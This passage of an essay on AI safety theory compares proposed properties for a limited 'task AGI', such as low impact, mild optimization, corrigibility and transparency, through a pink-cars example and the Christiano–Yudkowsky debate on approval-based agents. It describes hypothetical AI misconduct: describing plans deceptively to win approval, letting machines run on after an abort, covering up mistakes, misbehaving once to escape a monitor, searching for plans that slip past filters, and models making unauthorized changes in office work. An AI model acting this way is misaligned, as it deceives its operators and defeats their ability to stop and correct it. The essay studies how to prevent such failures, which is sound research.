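or about 0.6%. A company whose product misbehaves repeatedly in small ways will therefore probably find out. An AGI that intends to misbehave only once, during the pivotal task, gives the monitor a single chance, and it would have a strong reason not to mention its plan.

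## Judging the list as a whole

MIRI's writers did not expect any one of the six properties to work reliably on its own during a task that an AGI performs only once. They hoped that each would prevent some of the failures that the others did not.

### One plan and six properties

Suppose an AGI is told to paint every car on Earth pink, and its search produces the eight steps below. Yudkowsky listed most of these steps as separate dangers in 2016.

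| Step | Property meant to stop it | What else might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Paint tractors, toys and sheds too, in case they count as cars | Conservative concepts | Mild optimization, because the AGI needn't be that sure |
| Use poisonous paint because it is cheaper | Low impact, if the AGI predicts the deaths | Conservative planning, if people showed it only ordinary paint |
| Take over factories and computers to work faster | Limited domain | Low impact |
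| Release self-replicating nanomachines | Conservative planning, which flags the step | Operators who refuse it |
| Alter drivers' brains so that nobody notices the new color | Limited domain, because the AGI can't model minds well enough | Transparency |
| Build a second AI to check the cars forever | Mild optimization | Low impact |
| Describe the plan in whatever way gets it approved | Transparency | Limited domain, again because of minds |
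| Let the nanomachines carry on after the operators abort | Corrigibility | Low impact, if it covers what the machines do later |

The fifth step is in the plan only because of another safeguard, the impact penalty. Without that penalty, the AGI's plan wouldn't depend on whether drivers noticed the paint. If the AGI counts every surprised driver as a side effect, it has a reason to prevent the surprise, and its ignorance of minds may be the main thing stopping it.

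The last column also makes the plan look safer than it is, because the AGI is searching for plans that pass. Suppose one bad plan in 1,000 gets past the impact measure, one in 1,000 gets past conservative planning, and the two fail independently. If the search considers *N* bad plans, the expected number that pass both is

$$N \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{N}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

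A search that considers 1,000 bad plans will probably find none that pass both filters, but one that considers ten million will find about ten, which makes the filters useless. The protection they give therefore depends on how mildly the AGI optimizes.

It is also doubtful that the safety properties would fail independently. Low impact and any honest report to the operators both rely on the AGI's predictions, so if it doesn't know that the paint is poisonous, both fail. Conservative planning complements low impact better because it compares a step with past examples, so it can reject a strange paint even if the AGI doesn't know what the paint does.

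### Where the properties conflict

The properties can also conflict. Minimizing impact requires the hard search that mild optimization rules out. The designers could instead let the AGI accept any plan whose impact is below some limit, but a limit that is too strict brings the hard search back. Suppose that painting the cars in the ordinary way has an impact of 100 units. With a limit of 120, the AGI can stop at the first ordinary plan. With a limit of 10, every ordinary plan fails, and the AGI has to search for a bizarre one that passes, such as hiding the new color from everyone who would notice it.

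Mildness is hard to measure. Arbital would include in the AGI's total any optimization done by things the AGI builds or by optimizing processes that arise inside it by accident. Nobody can add up that total without seeing what goes on inside the system.

Transparency and conservatism may both exclude the only plans that would carry out a pivotal task. The designers would then have to relax at least one of them, and the definitions don't indicate which one or how far. Limiting how much the AGI models minds also makes transparency harder to achieve. If the AGI can't predict what people would object to, people have to check its plans themselves, so the plans have to be especially easy to follow. But an AGI that knows little about its readers will probably explain its plans badly.

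A narrow domain can also hide the side effects that the AGI is supposed to avoid. In an online discussion of task AGI, one defender of narrow domains suggested building a system that thinks only about a particular five cubic feet of space, or only about structures smaller than 10 micrometers. This seemed to remove the need to define "impact." Another participant replied that a system that optimized one small volume and ignored everything else would still affect everything else. He expected a system that built nanotechnology in a one-meter cube to release as much waste heat as a nuclear weapon.

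The defender accepted that this would be frightening in a system as intelligent as physics allows, but he had something weaker in mind. It would do a vast amount of work at the level of an ordinary engineer, with rare, short bursts at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. The cube could be sealed and placed in Antarctica or on the Moon, with people watching for toxic waste. He also pointed out that waste not designed to escape detection is much easier to notice than the result of a plan to evade the operators. The people outside the cube would then be responsible for avoiding side effects, which seems reasonable for a laboratory but doesn't work for nanomachines that have to leave the cube.

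Corrigibility and limited domain can conflict over the off switch. A system that never thinks about its shutdown button has no reason to disable it, but it also can't repair the button or report that somebody has cut the wire. The 2015 paper "Corrigibility" included this kind of active help among its requirements, but Arbital leaves it out of its basic definition of corrigibility because people might prefer an AI to be passive about its own shutdown.

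### How strongly the texts word each property

In describing the pink-cars task, Yudkowsky used "need" for some requirements and "should" for others. The designers "need" to convey the goal and somehow handle the word "just", and the AI "needs" to avoid shooting people or using poisonous paint. The AI "should" have an abort button and "should" not want more resources than the job takes. He mentions low impact only conditionally, for designers who are trying it. He may not have weighed every verb, but the distinction makes sense because certain results are necessary, while most of the properties are candidate ways of getting them.

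The table below compares this wording with MIRI's 2017 plan. The last column sorts the properties into the three grades of need: those even a weak machine would need, those an AGI needs because of its power, and those that serve as backups. MIRI didn't grade the properties, so these grades are inferences from its arguments.

| Property | Wording on Arbital | In the 2017 plan | Grade it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
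| Low impact | A "hope" that the idea has a simple core; an open problem | Absent | Needed because of power, unless mildness does the same job |
| Conservative concepts | "One component among others"; "mission-critical" if designers rely on it | Absent | Backup, unless nothing else excludes the bad cases |
| Mild optimization | An open problem; wanted together with low impact | Absent | Needed because of power if low impact fails, otherwise backup |
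| Corrigibility | An open problem; an abort button the AI "should" have | Absent | Needed because of power |
| Transparency | One word among the "further problems" | Developers "need to be able to" account for the computation | Needed because of power |
| Limited domain | A task AGI "may only need" limited powers | Success "much more likely" with the fewest capabilities | Mostly backup, though restraint in taking resources is needed |

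No property belongs entirely in the first grade, but parts of some do, since even a weak painting robot has to know what a car is. Taylor and colleagues were even more tentative about low impact, asking what kinds of goals would give a system a reason to avoid too large an impact.

The literature doesn't say that the pivotal act strictly requires all six properties. Of the six, MIRI (2017) uses "must" only for transparency. The plan does list a minimal aligned AGI as something the earlier steps require, but the reason given for making it minimal is that this improves the odds.

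Arbital's *Minimality principle* comes closest to a general derivation. It argues for the least dangerous thinking on the premise that "a marginally more powerful AI is marginally more dangerous". This gives designers a reason to prefer less of everything, but it doesn't establish a requirement, because it doesn't identify a point beyond which the task ends in catastrophe. Arbital derives mild optimization and the idea of a task AGI from the principle, but doesn't mention low impact, conservatism or corrigibility there.

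The omissions in the 2017 plan aren't strong evidence in the other direction, because "aligned" might cover several of the missing properties and MIRI left much of its strategy unpublished. In the discussion under *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Bensinger did describe one kind of stop mechanism, but it was organizational. He said that managers without technical training must not be able to interfere if the technical leaders need to abort the project or delete its code.

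### Yudkowsky's longer list

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a much fuller list in a work of fiction, describing how another world's civilization would build a limited AI in an emergency. That civilization has worked out the theory in case it ever needs to build the machine quickly, but it hasn't built one in advance because it considers any such machine a bomb.

The list has fifteen principles, plus a sixteenth that the fictional designers would leave out. Eight of the fifteen restate or refine the six properties. These eight are low impact, conservatism, listing what is permitted instead of what is banned, mild optimization, off switches in the machine and its plans, thinking in concepts close to the operators', not modelling minds in detail, and studying only what the task requires. Two more divide the work, by giving each part a short time horizon and by assigning the safety questions to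 separate components, and the remaining five add further principles.

One proposed property applies the idea of a task to every step of the machine's thinking, because limiting the overall task is little help if a step inside it never ends. For example, the machine would list ten members of a category rather than all of them, and would look for a solution only until it found one or five minutes had passed.

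Another proposed property is that the machine should not be conscious. The reason is moral, since imposing the rest of the list on a person would be a terrible way to treat them. Some readers doubted that designers could choose this, because consciousness might be an unavoidable side effect of intelligence.

A third puts bounds on utilities and probabilities. Suppose an AGI's score can fall without limit, and it sees a one-in-a-billion chance of an outcome a trillion times as bad as a spilled can of paint. The expected loss is

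$$10^{-9} \times 10^{12} = 1{,}000 \text{ spilled cans}$$

so the AGI's wildest guesses outweigh nearly everything it knows. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, that possibility can change a plan's score by at most one billionth. Yudkowsky also suggested a floor of about one in a million for the probabilities that the AGI considers. If it can't find an adequate plan without considering less likely events, it should stop and report an error. The floor has a price. An AGI that ignores a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people ignores 800 expected deaths, so somebody else has to look for such risks.

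The fourth addition is to avoid designs that could invert human values. A machine with a complete description of what people value also knows which outcome they would consider the worst. If a cosmic ray or a programming error changes $U$ to $-U$, the machine will pursue that outcome. A distant superintelligence could also blackmail the machine by threatening to bring it about. A pink-cars machine with its sign reversed would presumably keep cars from being pink. On Arbital, the main reason to leave out most of human values was to make the designers' job easier. In the 2022 list the reason is safety, so the designers would leave them out of a rushed machine even if they had the right description. The same worry applies to some extent to any detailed model of what people approve of, because it also shows what they would hate.

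Finally, operators should do the vital or dangerous parts of the thinking themselves when this wouldn't make the machine too slow to be useful. This depends on transparency, since people can't take over a step they don't understand.

The sixteenth principle is a general understanding of corrigibility, which the machine would use to work out safeguards its designers had forgotten. The fictional engineers consider this deep and elegant but much harder to pin down than the rest. If they could trust themselves to build this, they would build a better kind of machine altogether. Yudkowsky had taken much the same view on Arbital.

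This is the most complete list of its kind, but the engineers in the story have an advantage over any real project. They find it trivial to build a machine that lets people switch it off without trying to make them do so, and they think anyone who can't do this shouldn't build the machine at all. Utility indifference was an attempt to solve this off-switch problem, and it failed.

### The lists other people wrote

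Yudkowsky had invited readers to write their own lists before they saw his. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, wrote one in two or three hours. Its main idea is that the system should fail early, often and informatively, stopping with a full account of the problem if anything might be wrong. The list then calls for locality, which means the system should avoid affecting, thinking about or optimizing anything outside a small region that contains no people, no other powerful agents and none of its own hardware. Wentworth noted that these rules conflict in any realistic case, because a system that never thinks about distant things can't avoid affecting them by accident. He wanted the system to report that conflict as an error. He expected such a system to do nothing useful at first, apart from helping confused people understand more.

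Jan Kulveit wrote fifteen items in about forty minutes, adopting Yudkowsky's way of looking at the problem instead of his own. His list is more of a toolbox. One tool would discourage an AI from taking resources by penalizing the mutual information between the AI and some distant object, such as an asteroid. If *A* is the state of the AI and *E* the state of the asteroid, this is

$$I(A;E) = \sum_{a,e} p(a,e)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,e)}{p(a)\,p(e)}$$

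This measure is how much someone could learn about the asteroid by examining the AI. If the AI might send the asteroid left or right with equal probability, and its memory shows which, the value is 1 bit. But if the AI is certain to mine the asteroid to dust, its memory reveals nothing new and the value is zero. For the measure to detect the destruction, the designers would have to include a chance that the AI never turned on, as Armstrong and Levinstein did.

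Several of Kulveit's other tools conflict at least partly with Yudkowsky's principles. Kulveit suggested tripwires in parts of the environment that the AI doesn't know about, and small external programs that react quickly to strange behavior. Yudkowsky would accept these as extra barriers but wouldn't want a plan to depend on them. Kulveit also suggested keeping the AI unsure whether it is in a simulation, while Yudkowsky wanted it never to think about simulations. Kulveit's learned model of human values conflicts with the principle of avoiding designs that could invert those values. Both lists include mild optimization, short time horizons and understandable reasoning, but they differ on how much the machine should know about people.

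A third writer organized the problem by dividing an agent into three parts, which model the consequences of its actions, rank them and choose what to do. Each safeguard weakens one of these parts. For example, a limited domain weakens the modelling, and mild optimization weakens the choosing. But training rewards success, so the other parts may learn to compensate for the weakened one. None of the six definitions deals with this problem directly.

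Christiano thought that such an exercise would come down to taste, and he was not sure what anyone would do with a long list of items like "shuts down when asked". He wanted to know what about a system's training or operation would make it behave that way. One reader who later compared the lists found that most of the differences were matters of taste and that Yudkowsky's list wasn't clearly better. That is a fair criticism of the lists as rankings, but Yudkowsky and Kulveit contradict each other about what is dangerous, and at least some of those disagreements have a right answer.

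Wentworth warned against confusing rules for designers with goals for the system. "The operators should understand the plan" is a good rule for someone designing an AGI, but an AGI given it as a goal has a reason to make the operators feel that they understand, by any available means. Low impact is similarly useful as a rule that leads designers to give the machine a small job, but a machine that pursues it as a goal may try to stop the world from changing.

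Christiano's picture of honest and dishonest behavior helps explain what a good list might be for. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase. Its owner will rate an honest report fairly well and a clumsy cover-up badly, but will rate a perfect cover-up best because nothing seems wrong. High ratings therefore go to two very different kinds of behavior, with poorly rated behavior in between. Kulveit suggested that useful principles make the honest kind harder to leave or the dishonest kind harder to reach. Low impact might make the dishonest kind harder to reach, because an elaborate deception usually requires many changes to the world. Christiano thought the distinction was real but admitted that nobody could yet define a space of behaviors in which the two kinds are truly separate.

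### Learning the list from approval

Christiano's larger objection was that designers might not need to build in most of the properties. In a comment on Arbital, he explained how an "act-based" agent, which follows its user's short-term preferences, would treat an order to paint all cars pink. The agent would take the order as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The user would consider how well a step gets cars painted, but also whether it has side effects, uses poisonous paint or relies on a strange method. The agent would therefore learn to avoid these problems for the same reason that it learns to paint cars, and the designers wouldn't need a separate theory of impact or conservatism.

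His argument for relying on predicted approval, in the comments on Arbital's page about task AGI, concerns the altered genie that mostly predicts its user's answers instead of asking. He called it a "pseudo-genie", and as long as every prediction is right, it does what the original genie would have done. Let *G* be the event that the original genie fails catastrophically, and $E_i$ the event that prediction *i* is wrong. Then

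$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \le P(G) + \sum_i P(E_i)$$

If each of 10,000 predictions has a one-in-a-million chance of error, predicting adds at most one percentage point to the risk. Christiano called this his weak claim. His strong claim was that if the person behaves sensibly, only predictions that seem obviously and badly wrong can cause a catastrophe. He set aside one exception, in which the AI believes it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the user.

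He didn't think prediction errors had to be rare. Anyone who calls an error catastrophic has to explain why it would lead the system to pursue an alien goal intelligently. Most errors would lead the system to spend a while doing something its user didn't quite want, much like any other mistake at work.

Yudkowsky mostly accepted the weak claim but added conditions. A person who has answered 99 questions may answer the hundredth differently from one who hasn't seen them, so the system has to predict each answer as if the person had already answered the earlier questions. Replacing the person with predictions also must not give the system new ways to manipulate anyone. His main objection was that most genies worth building couldn't make reliable predictions at the most critical moments, so the conversion would fail then.

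He was less willing to accept "obviously wrong". He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person calls each one red. The tenth contains white balls, and the AI predicts "red". This looks absurd to the person, but it was the reasonable prediction from the evidence. The tenth barrel stands for questions about values that earlier answers don't settle, and he wanted a real person involved in those.

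Small errors can also add up. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of raising an important objection in each round of commands. Over 100 independent rounds, the chance of at least one objection is about 63%. A system that always predicts the most likely response would be right in 99% of rounds but would never predict an objection. Christiano could avoid this failure by having the system draw its answers at random from the predicted probabilities. That doesn't help with Yudkowsky's other version, in which things decline gradually over a million simulated rounds and no single prediction is far off.

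The two also misunderstood each other about what the argument assumed. Yudkowsky objected that a design which does pivotal things and never kills anyone except through a mistaken prediction would already solve the whole problem in principle. He expected any concrete proposal to contain some plan that the user would actually approve by mistake. Christiano answered that he was arguing for only one step of about ten, namely that if a safe genie exists, there is a fairly clear way to remove most of the human involvement. This result is narrower than it first appears, because the bound doesn't show how to make $P(G)$ small. The six properties are meant to do that.

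Christiano's approach can replace the list only if the first genie also learned its caution from approval. He hasn't shown that such learning carries over from a weak agent with simple plans to a clever one whose plans only appear to have a low impact. In 2017 he called adversarial training, in which developers look for cases where a system fails, the most plausible remedy for unreliable predictions. In Arbital's discussion of low impact, Yudkowsky wrote that he would be much less worried if a simple, trainable concept covered everything an AGI shouldn't do, left room for pivotal acts and had no strange extremes, but he didn't believe such a concept existed.

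But Yudkowsky's side has a similar gap. Nobody has specified "avoid unnecessary side effects" in a way that works outside small test environments. Christiano doubted that a system could follow instructions at all without predicting its user about as well as his own approach requires. Arbital itself raised the possibility that telling acceptable side effects from unacceptable ones requires a full account of human values.

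Other critics went further. One argued that an agent's values are a natural mathematical concept, whereas "undesirable" in "without undesirable side effects" has a complicated meaning, so building a sovereign might be easier. Another thought that low impact and corrigibility both require much of the same information about values. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can check a machine's guesses about human values against the world, since people can be fooled. A defender of task AGI added that, even if the limited machine were harder to design, nobody could build a sovereign within a year or two of the first AGI. He also thought that, if each were 95% right, a limited machine would risk far less suffering than a sovereign. This last point is the most persuasive reason to keep the list, because it holds even if the properties turn out to be no easier to define.

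Developers of language models have since taken an approach closer to Christiano's, training their models largely on judgments of the models' behavior. The unauthorized changes these models make in office work look like the ordinary errors Christiano expected misprediction to cause, which favors his view. But Yudkowsky's argument is about systems that search for plans nobody has thought of, and a model that cancels the wrong meetings isn't doing that.

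They also disagreed about how much human work it would take to keep people involved. Christiano thought the work could grow exponentially, because people may need AI advice to make the genie's longer-term decisions, and the AI advisers need people involved too. Suppose each decision depends on ten smaller ones. Four levels down there are 10,000 decisions, and six levels down there are a million. Yudkowsky's ten checkers, making 440 checks a day in total, would need about 23 days for 10,000 decisions and more than six years for a million. He hoped for between three months and two years before careless projects caught up, so whether a pivotal project has time to get real answers from people depends on how many levels of decisions it has. A company that runs millions of AI systems every day has too many decisions for people to answer at any depth, and will have to rely on predicted approval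 whether or not Christiano is right about its safety.
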